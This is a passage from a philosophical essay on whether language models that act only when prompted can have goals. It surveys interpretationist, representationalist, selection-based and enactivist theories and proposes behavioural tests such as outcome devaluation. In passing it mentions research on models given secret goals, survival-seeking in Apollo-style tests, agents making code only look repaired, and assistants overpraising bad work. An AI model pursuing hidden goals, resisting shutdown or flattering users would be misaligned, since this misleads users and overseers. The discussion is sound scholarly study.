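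In the same way, Frankish argues, a language model wants to play what he calls the chat game. The game has one player, who receives text from an unknown source and has to reply as a cooperative person would, by being truthful, relevant, clear and suitably informative. A prompt can change the rules for one session, for example by asking for fiction or verse. On his account, the model says that Balzac married in Berdychiv because it takes this to be a good move, and it has no further purpose. Frankish therefore calls such models "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have many beliefs but only one basic desire.

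He considers whether the model might instead be trying to predict the next word. An observer would then have to attribute to it extremely detailed beliefs about sequences of words, which would be hardly any easier than working through the model's design. He also asks why people don't count as playing the chat game. He thinks they might if they only talked, but what they say fits together with what they do when they aren't talking, and explaining both requires attributing a much wider range of desires to them.

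This last argument now supports attributing more desires to some models. A coding agent may report that a test fails because of a faulty library, then replace the library and run the test again. Its words fit with its other actions, and an observer can predict both by supposing that it wants the test to pass. Frankish was writing about chatbots. If his game were extended to include editing files, winning at chess, losing at chess and repairing a program would all be moves in it. An observer who knew only that the model wants to play could then predict almost nothing about its behavior without reading the prompt.

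Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model's varied behaviour might come from a more specific aim, a stable goal of pleasing the user. A dinner guest who praises opera to one neighbour and mocks it to another may have a steady aim of being liked. On this view, a model that contradicts itself from one session to the next may be saying things it doesn't believe. But almost any inconsistency could count as an attempt to please, so supporting the suggestion would require some evidence of what the model believes apart from what it tells people.

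The proposed aims do predict different behavior. The table compares how a model with each aim would probably respond to three messages.

| Aim | "My cat died this morning" | A hopeful author asks for an honest opinion of a bad novel | A request for a letter threatening a neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Please the user | Offers comfort | Praises it | Writes the letter |
| Carry out instructions | Has no instruction to carry out | Criticises it | Writes the letter |
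| Help without causing harm | Offers comfort | Criticises it tactfully | Declines |
| Play the chat game | Makes a fitting reply | Criticises it | Writes the letter, unless training has added a rule against it |

Current assistants generally offer sympathy about the cat and decline to write the letter, so an aim of simply obeying explains their behavior poorly. They have often overpraised bad novels, which an aim of pleasing users explains better than an aim of helping them. No single aim explains all of this behavior, but either a mixture of aims or Millière's collection of separate tendencies could.

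### Clerks, calculators and conditional goals

Saying that a model "wants to do what it is told" might attribute a goal to it, or might only repeat that it does what it is told. A pocket calculator performs any calculation someone types, and nobody thinks it wants to. If a shopkeeper types 7 × 8 when she means 7 × 9, it still displays 56.

A clerk who acts only on orders may be quite different. If her supervisor tells her to send a letter to an address she knows is out of date, she looks up the new one. When two orders conflict, she asks which matters more, and when the office telephone stops working, she goes upstairs to find out what he needs. Her methods change with the circumstances, but the supervisor still gets what he wanted. Her colleague sends the letter to the old address and sits beside the dead telephone. He follows orders too, but saying that he wants to follow them explains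 nothing more about him.

A language model resembles the first clerk in some ways. Given the misspelled request "white a poem about autumn", it writes the poem. It may point out that an instruction would break the user's program, or ask what an ambiguous request means. This is some evidence of a general aim, but training also rewards such responses, so they could be separate habits rather than signs of one aim. Unfamiliar obstacles would be a better test than misspellings. For example, one could give an agent an instruction that rests on a false assumption it could discover only by checking, and see whether it checks. The dead telephone is harder to reproduce, because a model that receives no input can't look for any. But an agent loop could keep running after its task list was empty, and the agent might then look for further instructions, stop, or find something else to do.

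The first clerk's goal could also be conditional. Let *G* be any outcome that a prompt might request. The following claims are easy to confuse:

*Readiness: if a prompt requests G, the model will come to want G.*

*Conditional goal: the model already wants G to come about if a prompt requests it.*

*Goal of serving: the model wants people to make requests, and wants to fulfil them.*

All of them predict that the model will try to win once a user tells it to, but they differ in what they predict it will do before then. A person who already wants an umbrella if it rains will pack one in the morning, while someone who would only start to want one on getting wet will not. Preparation is therefore a sign that a conditional goal exists before its condition is met. An agent with such a goal might keep a document easy to translate in case the user later asks for a French version, even though nobody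 has mentioned French.

A hotel porter with the conditional goal of answering the bell whenever it rings could apparently satisfy that goal by disconnecting the bell. Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley argued in 2008 that when the condition of a conditional desire fails, the desire is cancelled, and so is neither satisfied nor frustrated. On this view, disconnecting the bell wouldn't satisfy the porter's goal. If he instead had the goal of serving guests, he would have a reason to mend the bell. Similarly, a model with the goal of serving might steer a conversation towards further requests, which a model with only a conditional goal would have no reason to do. Chatbots do often end their replies by offering more help, although this could easily be a habit from training.

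### A separate agent in each session

Goldstein and Levinstein's other reply to the instability objection is that if winning at chess and writing poems don't belong under one aim, they may belong to different agents. They suggest that each session produces an agent with its own beliefs and desires. The one that plays chess wants to win and has no interest in poetry, and the one that writes poetry the next day doesn't care about chess. Their different desires are then no more a sign of instability than the different desires of two people. The main argument for this view is that chess and poetry are hard, and the best explanation of how well the model does at them within a session is that something is trying to do them.

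It is hard, however, to say where one of these agents ends and another begins. If a user interrupts the chess game to ask for a poem, one session has two successive aims. One could say that the agent changed its mind, as people do, but then it is less clear why a new session should bring a new agent. Nicholas Carlini's compiler raises the opposite problem, because many sessions served one goal. If each of its nearly 2,000 sessions had its own agent, then many short-lived agents happened to share that goal, and only the instructions, the files and the loop lasted for the whole project.

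The view also affects the comparison with a sleeping person. If the goal of winning belongs to an agent that exists only in one session, no agent is left to have that goal after the session ends. The agent might keep its goal while the user thinks about a move, since the text of the game still exists and the session can resume. But the weights alone would contain only what is needed to produce such agents.

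*Where is the Mind?* (2026) lists several things a user might be talking to. One is the model, which is abstract and need not be running anywhere. A particular piece of hardware running the model is more concrete, but a provider may use several machines for one conversation, so the user would be talking to several individuals in turn. A third candidate is the virtual instance, the model as it runs on one conversation, whichever machines it runs on. But providers also sometimes switch models during a conversation, for instance by sending harder questions to a model trained to reason at length. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, therefore favours the thread, a series of virtual instances that each take over the conversation from the last. *Where is the Mind?* defends the virtual instance even when models are switched, and so allows such a conversation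 to involve more than one mind.

If the provider switches models halfway through a game that the user has told the chatbot to win, the new model receives the instruction in the text and plays on. The thread is a natural bearer of this kind of goal. But if the first model's weights gave it a lasting reluctance to sacrifice its queen, the second might not share it, because the text passes on only what someone has written down. Built-in goals seem to belong to a model, or to an instance of one, more than to a thread. The right bearer may therefore depend on the goal.

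Chalmers calls these entities quasi-agents with quasi-desires, meaning roughly that one can interpret their behaviour as if they had desires. He avoids claiming that any of them has real desires, which lets people discuss what a chatbot is trying to do without first settling what a desire is. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), a blog post, objects that philosophers will eventually have to decide whether a model has the quasi-state or the real one. Very simple systems also qualify as having quasi-desires, unless the interpretation must improve predictions. Without that requirement, ELIZA, a 1960s program that turned people's statements back into questions, might have a quasi-desire to hear about their families.

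### Goals that belong to a character

*Simulators*, a 2022 essay by a writer known as janus, compares a model like GPT-3 to the laws of physics. The laws govern everything people do but don't share anyone's aims. In the same way, a model can generate one character who wants revenge and another who wants peace without favouring either.

Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds developed a similar idea in a 2023 *Nature* article on role play. They described the model as an improviser that keeps a range of possible characters open and narrows it as the conversation goes on. They illustrated this with the game of twenty questions. A person playing the game thinks of an object and answers each question about it, but a model may answer consistently without having settled on an object. If the user has it generate the final answer several times, it may name a different object each time. A character's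 goals could be just as unsettled. If a user asks a model to play a villain with a secret plan, there may be no fact about what the plan is until the villain reveals it.

Marks and colleagues wrote the beginning of Claude Opus 4's reasoning for it, saying that it should be careful not to reveal its secret goal. The model completed the sentence with "making paperclips", an aim often mentioned in stories and essays about dangerous AI. The researchers find it extremely implausible that training had given the model this aim, and think it chose a secret that would suit an AI character. The model then gave the user a harmless answer and did nothing to pursue the goal it had described.

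A Claude model that ran a vending business told a customer it would deliver goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. This is easier to explain if the model was writing the part of a shopkeeper than if it was reporting its own plans.

Even if the Assistant is a character, something behind it might have goals too. Marks and colleagues contrast two views of the model. In one, it is a "shoggoth", a monster from horror fiction, and it wears the Assistant as a mask for reasons of its own. In the other, it is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no stake in what the Assistant does.

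Keeling and Street argue that the mind belongs to the character. They begin with a case that seems to count against them, in which two friends play the role-playing game Dungeons and Dragons, Roberta as a ruthless queen and Callum as a bard. Callum can predict the queen's actions by thinking about what the queen wants, but he can predict them equally well by thinking about Roberta, who wants to keep the game going and knows what the queen is like. This second explanation requires only the two players' minds, instead of four. It also covers the moments when the friends stop playing to argue about the rules. Keeling and Street conclude that the queen has no mind of her own.

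They think the parallel fails for a chatbot, because it has no equivalent of Roberta behind it. Several models may contribute to one conversation, and evidence about how models behave outside the dialogue format suggests to them that the model by itself has no coherent psychology. They conclude that it is best to attribute beliefs and desires to the character, provided that a mind is whatever one has to posit to predict a system efficiently. They don't try to prove this account of what a mind is.

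The philosopher Jonathan Birch also rejects characters. He notes that ten replies in a conversation may come from ten data centres, and that within one model, different questions may go to different sub-networks. Only the written record connects the steps, so he calls the companion people feel they are talking to a "persisting interlocutor illusion". Keeling and Street answer that two running copies of the same model are duplicates, with the same tendencies and the same text to work from. They also locate the character in the conversation rather than in any machine, so it can survive a change of model.

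To show that the character is more than a projection, they compare it with Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*. Two castaways guessing what Wilson thought would have no reason to agree, whereas two users who disagree about whether a chatbot will refuse a request can find out by making the request.

This is a good reply to Birch, but it doesn't by itself show that the goals belong to the character rather than the model. If a model shows an aim only while writing the Assistant's lines, the aim could belong to either, just as a person who cares about something only at work still cares about it. Keeling and Street's account also fits conversations better than long agent loops, because they think a character emerges as the user and the model form expectations about each other, and an agent that works alone for two weeks has no user to do this with.

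On the character view, the Assistant between sessions is like a part that no actor is playing, and it sounds odd to say that Hamlet wants revenge while the theatre is closed. But the view doesn't imply that all of a character's goals come from prompts. A user who asks for a villain supplies the villain's aims, whereas post-training produces the default Assistant. Any aim that the Assistant brings to unrelated conversations is therefore built in, even if, strictly speaking, it belongs to the character rather than the model.

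### A criterion for built-in goals

A useful criterion for a built-in goal can leave open who has it:

*A goal is built in if the model pursues it across prompts that neither state nor imply it, at some cost to the task that the prompts set.*

Suppose users ask a travel assistant for the cheapest way to travel between two cities, and the assistant seems to favour one airline that no prompt mentions. If that airline is the cheapest option for 40 trips out of 100, an assistant that only did its job would recommend it 40 times. One that recommends it 75 times must have given the wrong answer at least 35 times. The criterion requires this kind of sacrifice in the assigned task because, without it, the recommendations might show only that the airline is cheap.

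The assistant must also pursue the outcome, not merely produce it. A model that overuses a word even when told to stop has a habit, but it isn't trying to achieve anything. The travel assistant would look more purposeful if it searched elsewhere when the airline was missing from its usual list, or exaggerated the train's delays. If it recommended the airline only because it misread the prices, correcting that mistake would end the bias.

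Trying many different prompts guards against a hint in any one of them. The Apollo tests that Gefter identified as the source of Hinton's story could not meet the criterion, because the prompt told the model to achieve its goal at all costs. Researchers have since run experiments without such instructions, but it can be hard to tell what a prompt implies. The paperclip example suggests that just casting a model as an AI with a secret can bring in aims from fiction. A sceptic could go further and say that any prompt containing the word "AI" implies a wish to survive, since so many stories give machines one. This suspicion is reasonable only if the sceptic accepts a way to test it, such as casting the model as a tax clerk instead. If the model pursues its survival just as often in that role, stories about AI are not a good explanation.

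Some built-in goals would not meet the criterion, which is sufficient but not necessary. A model that really wanted to help people would usually do so by carrying out its task, without doing the task any worse. To detect this aim, we would need cases where helping the user requires something other than following the instruction, as it did for the clerk with the out-of-date address. A model that went to some trouble to correct such instructions, in situations unlike those it was trained on, would be showing an aim of its own.

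A sceptic could still point out that the dialogue format casts the model as an assistant, and that assistants help people. The format may well imply this, but it doesn't specify what counts as helping when a user wants praise for a bad novel. If two models receive the same text, and one reliably finds ways to protect the author's feelings while the other finds ways to improve the book, the prompt can't account for the difference.

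## What other theories of goals say about prompted systems

On the dispositional theory, a model that reliably finds ways to protect an author's feelings has a different goal from one that finds ways to improve the book. Philosophers who reject that theory may disagree. Some identify a system's goals by what best explains its behaviour, others by an inner representation, a history of selection or a need to stay alive. They also differ over whether it matters that a model waits for a prompt.

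### Interpretationism

Daniel Dennett, whose theory Frankish used, and Donald Davidson hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if supposing that it has them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), spell out what "well" means. The explanation should predict accurately, apply in many circumstances that we can specify independently, and be easy to use. We can easily say that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground, but we can't specify independently when an apple will want this, so the explanation predicts almost nothing. If a woman buys coffee because she wants some, we can predict that she will refuse a fourth cup and may well buy another tomorrow. Atomic physics would predict her behaviour more accurately, but nobody could do the calculation.

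People can be wrong about which explanations are good. We can predict what ELIZA does, including its mistakes, better by treating it as a table of stock replies than by treating it as curious. But someone who chatted with it for an hour might still insist that it was curious about him.

Lederman and Mahowald think interpretationists already have a case for attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to language models. Suppose a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history and asks what Lu is like. The model may answer that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. The weights explain this answer in principle, but it is far easier to explain it by supposing that the model believes Lu teaches French history. Attributing beliefs can also help us predict what a model will say when it makes things up. If it claims without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can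 predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge.

In one example, a model uses an invented name, "Marion Starlight", for Robespierre. On a standard theory of names, whoever introduces a name must intend it to refer to someone. Anyone who denies that models have intentions must therefore either say that the name refers to nobody or explain the origin of names differently. Coining a name is a very small goal, though, and interpretationists have more to explain when a coding agent keeps revising a program until it works.

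On this theory, needing a prompt doesn't count against a system's having goals, because prompts are among the circumstances in which a good explanation has to predict what the system does. Between prompts there is no behaviour to explain, but the same is nearly true of a sleeping person, and an explanation on which she had new goals every morning would be worse than one on which she kept the old ones. David Lewis's version of the theory makes it even easier to attribute goals to an idle model. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) explains that Davidson's interpreter may use only facts about behaviour, whereas Lewis's may use every physical fact about the system. Those facts include a model's weights, even when nobody is running it.

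Critics object that this view makes goals depend on the limits of whoever is explaining the behavior. We explain what people do by what they want because we can't calculate their behavior from physics, but a computer does the equivalent calculation for a model every time the model runs.

Dennett replied with a story about a Martian who can predict everything on Earth from physics alone. The Martian and a human watch a woman take a phone call from her husband, who says he is bringing his boss home for dinner. She asks him to buy some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian predicts this too, after an enormous calculation, but can't understand how the human did it with so little information. Dennett concluded that the Martian has missed a real pattern. Similarly, someone who knows that an agent is trying to repair a program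 may be able to predict what the program will do tomorrow without calculating any tokens. If such predictions usually failed, an interpretationist would have to stop attributing the goal.

### Representationalism

Jerry Fodor held that a goal is an internal state that represents an outcome and helps cause the system to bring it about. Behaviour is evidence of such a state, but a system could behave the same way without one.

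Knowing what a state represents is not enough to identify a goal. Chalmers points out that if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a network, it might represent an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even when a state represents a complete thought, such as that a bank will fail, the system could believe it, suppose it for the sake of argument or aim to make it true. The thought is a goal only if it combines with the system's beliefs to steer the system towards the bank's failure.

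Goldstein and Levinstein expect this theory to be easier to apply to language models than interpretationism. Researchers have much less behavioural evidence about models than about people, but they can examine everything inside a model. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that models have internal states that represent the world, but leave open whether any of these states plays the role of a desire.

In a language model, a state that represents an outcome might exist only while the network is processing a prompt, but that could be long enough for it to count as a goal. When a cyclist swerves round a pothole, her aim of missing it lasts about a second, and we would still call it an aim.

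It is less clear how such a state could guide a task that takes hours. Either the network preserves the goal in the numbers it keeps from processing earlier text, or it has to reconstruct the goal at each step. Reconstruction need not be a problem, since people also recover their aims after an interruption, for example by looking at a half-written letter. But if the network reconstructed a different aim every few steps, an agent might work first to repair a program and then only to make it look repaired. Each aim might count as a goal while it lasted, but no single goal would explain what the agent did over the whole task.

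Chalmers also places standing goals in the weights, but weights can produce a representation of checkmate without containing it, even if they do so whenever someone asks for a game. A strict representationalist could therefore say that an idle model has no goals, only what it needs to form them. By the same standard, a sleeping person would have goals only if her brain stored them as representations.

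The best-known objection to representationalism comes from Dennett, who reported a programmer's remark that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark usefully and accurately described how the program played, but nothing in the program represented this aim. Fodor replied in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that only attitudes that cause something must be explicitly represented. The program's moves came from other representations, which tended to bring the queen out early. A model that usually pleases its users might be similar. If its behaviour came from many trained habits, none of which represented pleasing anyone, an interpretationist might still say that it aims to please, but Fodor would not.

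Fred Dretske's version, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), ties desire to learning, a requirement that is harder for language models to meet. Roughly, an animal wants food if it is in a state that makes food rewarding, so that whatever behavior gets it food becomes more likely in future. Success in a session doesn't change a model's weights, so a model in ordinary use may have no basic desires on this account, even if it never has to wait for a prompt. However, learning may be a common effect of desire rather than part of it, since a man whose brain injury stopped him learning from rewards might still go to the fridge because he wanted a beer.

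Another question is how a model's states could represent anything. In 1990 Stevan Harnad described someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more unknown symbols. A model trained on text seems to be in the same position. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that some models, particularly those trained on human feedback, can avoid this problem because their causal history connects their internal states to the world. They think a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient. They don't claim that these models understand anything, but if they are right, a model's history can help determine what its states are about. Ruth Millikan's theory gives history an even larger role.

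### What training selected

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound. Pumping is its function because earlier hearts helped animals survive and reproduce by pumping, not by making the sound. Millikan extended this idea to minds in 1984. On her theory, a desire's function is to help bring about the outcome it represents, and the desire keeps this function even if it never succeeds.

A system that acts only when prompted can still have functions, because a trait can have a function even if nothing ever triggers it. The function of the gag reflex is to protect people from choking, even in someone who never chokes. A model's training ends before a user first prompts it, so any functions that training gave it are already in place.

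Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think training is the right kind of history to create aims, because it keeps what scores well and weakens what scores badly. This is not obvious, since, as they note, a model has no ancestors or genes, and nobody designs its individual weights as an engineer designs the parts of an orange juicer. Goldstein and Levinstein add that evolution and training both favour some results over others, although mutations are random and training adjusts weights in a chosen direction. Cappelen and Dever also argue that since models plainly have aims, we should look for whatever in their history explains those aims. A sceptic won't accept that starting point, but can still consider what aims training would produce.

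In pre-training, the algorithm adjusts the weights θ to reduce the average of

*−log P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ; θ)*

over the training text, where xₙ₊₁ is the token that actually came next. If a model gives that token a probability of 0.5, its error is about 0.69. At a probability of 0.9, the error falls to about 0.11. The simplest conclusion is that training selects for predicting text.

Cappelen and Dever think training makes a model aim at truth. They argue that the millions of people who wrote the training text mostly meant to say something true, and that a network trained on largely true text will write largely true text. But when a page claimed that the Earth was flat, training favoured weights that predicted the page's next false claim over weights that would have corrected it. Emma Borg similarly argues that the standard for a model's output is plausibility rather than truth. Cappelen and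 Dever respond that people are often irrational too, and we still think they aim at truth. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a careless person who says something false has fallen short of that aim, while a model that correctly continues a flat-earther's essay has done what it was trained to do.

Training on human approval leaves a similar uncertainty, because rewarding answers people like might select for helping them, for seeming to help them or for getting high ratings. Philosophers have long argued about a comparable case: what a toad's visual state represents when the toad snaps at small, dark, moving objects. Karen Neander says it represents small, dark, moving objects, because the state evolved to respond to them. Millikan says it represents food, because snapping helped the toad's ancestors only when they caught food. Applying Neander's approach to a model means looking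 at which features of an answer the network responds to, while applying Millikan's means looking at why the response was rewarded in training. If raters often preferred flattery to accurate criticism, the model was rewarded for winning their approval, whether or not its answers helped anyone.

A system may also pursue something other than what selection favoured. People like sweet things because sugar fed their ancestors, but a man who drinks diet cola isn't trying to get calories. Similarly, a model trained for high ratings might aim for tidy code instead, because tidy code usually got high ratings. Its training history suggests which goals to look for, but doesn't show which ones it has.

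Some critics say that any goal produced by training belongs to the trainers. Cappelen and Dever reply that parents instil many of their children's interests, which are still the children's own. They also describe giving a model a chess position and asking it to choose whether to play to win or to lose. The prompt leaves the aim open, so the model can pick one and play accordingly. One objection is that the model chose only because somebody asked. Cappelen and Dever answer that people seldom choose their interests because of some further interest. That seems right about people, but the model's choice is better evidence of a goal if it depends on something than if the model chooses to lose in half its runs regardless of the position, as it would by flipping a coin.

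The main objection to the whole theory is that history seems irrelevant to what a system is trying to do now. In 1987 Davidson imagined that lightning struck a swamp and by chance produced an exact physical duplicate of him, which walked to his house and appeared to write philosophy. On Millikan's theory the duplicate has no goals, since nothing selected its states for anything. In the same way, random numbers that happened to match a trained model's weights would give us a system without goals that behaved exactly like the trained one. Millikan accepts such consequences. She thinks that a state can fail only if there is something it is supposed to do, and that history determines what this is. (Ordinary copies of a model are not a problem for her, because they get their weights from the trained original.)

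### Enactivism

Enactivists think a system can have goals only if something is at stake for the system itself. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word "autopoiesis" for the way a living cell produces the parts that produce it, including its membrane. In 2005 Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out that a cell must be open to its surroundings to take in food but also close itself off to remain distinct from them. It has to regulate what crosses its membrane, so some things around it are good for it and others are bad.

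Barandiaran and Almendros base their case against language models on three conditions for agency, which Barandiaran set out with Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde in 2009. They consider each condition necessary and the three together sufficient.

*Individuality* requires a system to produce or at least sustain itself, and so to distinguish itself from its surroundings. A language model depends on people and machines to maintain it. Barandiaran and Almendros also find it hard to say what the individual would be. The text changes as the model runs, the network is a set of operations applied to that text, and the hardware works the same way whatever it computes.

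*Normativity* requires the system's own activity to determine what counts as success or failure for it. A cell that takes in poison may fall apart, so poison is bad for it whatever anyone else thinks. A model doesn't have to do anything to avoid falling apart, and developers chose the error function that shaped it. Barandiaran and Almendros add that a model never realises it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it to look. That claim is out of date, because models that reason at length now often correct themselves before they answer. But the argument doesn't depend on it, because a system can find mistakes by someone else's standards, as a spelling checker does by its users'.

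*Interactional asymmetry* requires a system to be the source of its actions and to regulate its interactions with its surroundings according to its own norms. When a nurse turns a patient over in bed, the movement serves the patient's interests but isn't the patient's action. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a model to something that rolls downhill after a prompt has pushed it. They accept that agent loops help, since a model's outputs can affect what it does next, and they consider its failure to meet this requirement only partial.

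Of the three conditions, only asymmetry has much to do with prompting. A model that started itself every morning might come closer to meeting it, but would still fail the other two. According to the essay in Quanta Magazine, AI agents that carry out long plans also lack real autonomy.

Di Paolo described to Quanta Magazine a robot that would care about what it did. It would keep its skills only by using them, but using them could make it overheat. It would have to manage its temperature and energy while preserving the skills it needs to do so. It might ask to put off a demanding task until tomorrow, or refuse to go to Mars. Such a robot could spend much of its time waiting for requests and still have goals, because what it did would affect whether it could keep functioning.

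Some AI research borrows from this view. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds one aspect of normativity in reinforcement learning, where evaluation is part of the system's continuing interaction with its surroundings. *OpenLife* (2026), a project on agents built from language models, defines life-like autonomy as acting in ways that help one continue to exist. Suppose such an agent had to earn money to pay for its computing, and its owners would delete it if the money ran out. It would have something to lose, but an enactivist could reply that the owners invented this danger and could remove it, whereas a starving cell breaks down regardless of what anybody decides.

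### A bacterium, a suicidal drone and a person indifferent to survival

Barandiaran and Almendros use a bacterium swimming towards sugar as a standard example of an agent. It makes its own parts, needs sugar to go on doing so, and changes direction to get more. On Millikan's theory, the swimming also has a purpose, because swimming towards sugar fed the bacterium's ancestors. Interpretationists have less reason to attribute a goal, because a short description of the cell's sensors and motors may predict its movements just as easily. Representationalists can point to a chemical record that lets the cell compare the current sugar level with the level a few seconds ago, but it is doubtful that any state in the cell works as a desire.

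The theories disagree in the opposite way about a drone that looks for a radar station and destroys itself by crashing into it. The drone flies round hills in its way and changes course if the station moves. An interpretationist can say that it wants to hit the station, at least if this predicts its route better than a description of its program would. A representationalist can look for a stored target that controls its steering. If engineers trained the drone by rewarding hits, selection also favoured hitting things. But the drone fails the enactivist conditions, because it doesn't sustain itself and its engineers supplied its standard of success.

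Anyone being chased by the drone would find it hard to believe that it had no goal. Part of this disagreement may be about words. Barandiaran and Almendros use "goal" for both people and machines, "purpose" only for people, and "end state" only for machines. They could therefore say that the drone has a goal in a loose sense but no purpose of its own. They need not object to the drone destroying itself, since a honeybee may also die after stinging an intruder, though it kept itself alive until then.

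A woman who doesn't mind dying and spends her last months cataloguing moths, often forgetting to eat, would be a harder case for enactivists. If every goal had to serve survival, finishing the catalogue could not be one of hers. Barandiaran and Almendros avoid this result by allowing habits as well as metabolism to sustain an identity. Their example is a philosopher who strives to write a good paper because being a philosopher is part of who they are. In the same way, the woman may be preserving her identity as a naturalist, even though this harms her body.

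This reply makes it harder to exclude language models. If a network of habits can support goals that do nothing for the body, perhaps a model's trained tendencies can too. An enactivist can answer that human habits sustain themselves through use, whereas prompting a model doesn't change its weights. This difference is important, but engineers could reduce it by letting a model keep learning from what it does, even if it still acted only when prompted. An enactivist could also say that the woman's habits depend on a living body even when they harm it. A critic would then ask why a goal that doesn't serve the body should need one.

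Of the four theories, only enactivism could rule out goals in a system just because it needs a prompt. A purely reactive system would fail the asymmetry condition, one of enactivism's three necessary conditions. But enactivists would say that a current model has no goals of its own even if it started itself without a prompt.

| Theory | Verdict on a prompted language model | Deciding fact | Would starting itself change the verdict? |
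|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretationism | It has goals if attributing them explains its behaviour well | How accurately, widely and easily the attribution predicts what it does | No, unless its behaviour became easier or harder to explain |
| Representationalism | It may have goals during a run, but strict versions deny them to an idle model | Whether an internal state represents an outcome and steers the model towards it | No, although longer runs could keep a goal active for longer |
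| Selected functions | It can have goals, but it is often unclear which | What training favoured, and why | No |
| Enactivism | It has no goals of its own | Whether it sustains itself and has something at stake in what it does | No, because it would still lack individuality and normativity |

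## Testing whether prompted behaviour is directed at a goal

Most of these theories allow a system that acts only when prompted to have goals. Whether a particular model has any then depends partly on how it behaves once prompted. It may act to bring something about, or the prompt may only trigger a habit. Psychologists faced the same question with rats. A rat that presses a lever whenever someone puts it in a certain box may be trying to get food, or it may press because it has always done so there.

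### Levers and spoiled food

In the 1980s, psychologists began to separate these possibilities by making a reward worthless after an animal had learned to earn it, a procedure called outcome devaluation. *Investigating habits* describes an early experiment by Christopher Adams in which animals learned to press a lever for a reward. Adams then paired the reward with lithium chloride, a drug that causes nausea, until the animals disliked the reward. When he returned them to the lever, pressing it no longer produced anything.

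If pressing had still brought food, an animal could have tasted it and learned on the spot to stop. Without the food, it had a reason to press less only if it could combine two things it already knew, that pressing brought this food and that the food was now nasty. Moderately trained animals did press less. According to *A Unified Theoretical Framework for Cognitive Sequencing*, overtrained rats carry on as though the reward were as good as ever. Psychologists call the first kind of action goal-directed and the second a habit.

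A queasy animal might press a lever less because it does less of everything. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* explains a design, used by Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson, that controls for this. An animal learns two actions, such as pressing a lever for food pellets and pulling a chain for sugar solution, and then eats its fill of one reward. If its actions are goal-directed, it should cut back on the action that earned that reward and keep up the other. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* reports a similar experiment, in which mice had 45 minutes to fill up on a flavoured liquid food before each test. Mice with limited training pressed the lever less after filling up on the flavour it had earned than after filling up on a different one.

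A companion test changes the link between action and reward but not the reward itself. After an animal has learned to press a lever for food, the experimenter starts delivering the food whether or not the animal presses, and the animal then presses less.

The experimenter starts every session in these studies, but nobody concludes that all the presses are habits. Whether a press is a habit or goal-directed depends on whether it is sensitive to its outcome. Animals can fail this kind of test even when they look very purposeful. In an experiment Wayne Hershberger published in 1986, a food cup moved in the same direction as a chick, but twice as fast. A chick could reach the food only by walking away and letting the cup catch up, but the chicks mostly kept chasing it.

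The tests give less clear results in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* describes five experiments, run between 2011 and 2016, in which researchers tried and failed to turn people's goal-directed actions into habits through repetition. The two tests can also give conflicting results. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* notes that rats with damage to hippocampal structures may respond to devaluation but not to free food. Failing one test therefore does not prove that an action has no goal.

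### A devaluation test for a model

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) proposes a version of the experiment for language-model agents. The experimenter first uses rewards to train the agent to perform an action that earns some outcome. The experimenter then devalues the outcome, either by telling the agent that it is now worthless or by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase without saying so.

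Suppose training has rewarded a coding agent thousands of times for running a project's tests after each change. In a new session, it reads in a project file that the tests broke a month ago and now report a pass whatever the code does. If it starts checking its changes some other way, it was probably running the tests to find errors. If it keeps running them and citing the results, it is more like the overtrained rat. The file should tell the agent only that the test results have lost their value, because an agent told to stop running the tests could stop out of obedience.

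The proposal comes with a warning that devaluation tasks are simple enough for a system to solve in many ways. A model could also match human results just by extrapolating from text, since people have written a great deal about what sensible agents do when a reward becomes worthless. Disguising the experiment as ordinary work would only partly solve this second problem.

*Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) reports a related measurement. On each trial, the model must output one of six codes, which stand for choosing option A, choosing option B, vetoing, deferring, recalling an earlier commitment or marking the output as invalid. The experimenters fix the correct code in advance and keep it out of the prompt. They check whether the model's choice changes when the decisive fact changes and stays the same when irrelevant cues change. They score only the code,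 so a model gets no credit for a persuasive explanation of the wrong action.

### Agent or device

Computer scientists have looked for criteria that would apply to any system with inputs and outputs. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of explanation of the same behaviour. A device explanation specifies how the system responds to each input. An agent explanation specifies what the system is trying to achieve and works out its actions from that. The comparison has three steps:

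1. List the possible devices and the possible goals, and give each a weight.
2. Calculate how probable the observed behaviour is on each, then take the weighted average for devices (*D*) and for agents (*A*).
3. Starting from even odds, calculate the probability that the system is an agent, which is *A* / (*A* + *D*).

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Treated as a device, the triangle could respond only to its last move and whatever was in front of it, which still allows about 280 trillion sets of rules. Treated as an agent, it could have one of four goals, each to reach a particular balloon, and it could make mistakes.

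| Path | Better explanation | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 200 million to 1 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | Device | More than 10 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Makes 100 random moves | Device | About 12 to 1 |

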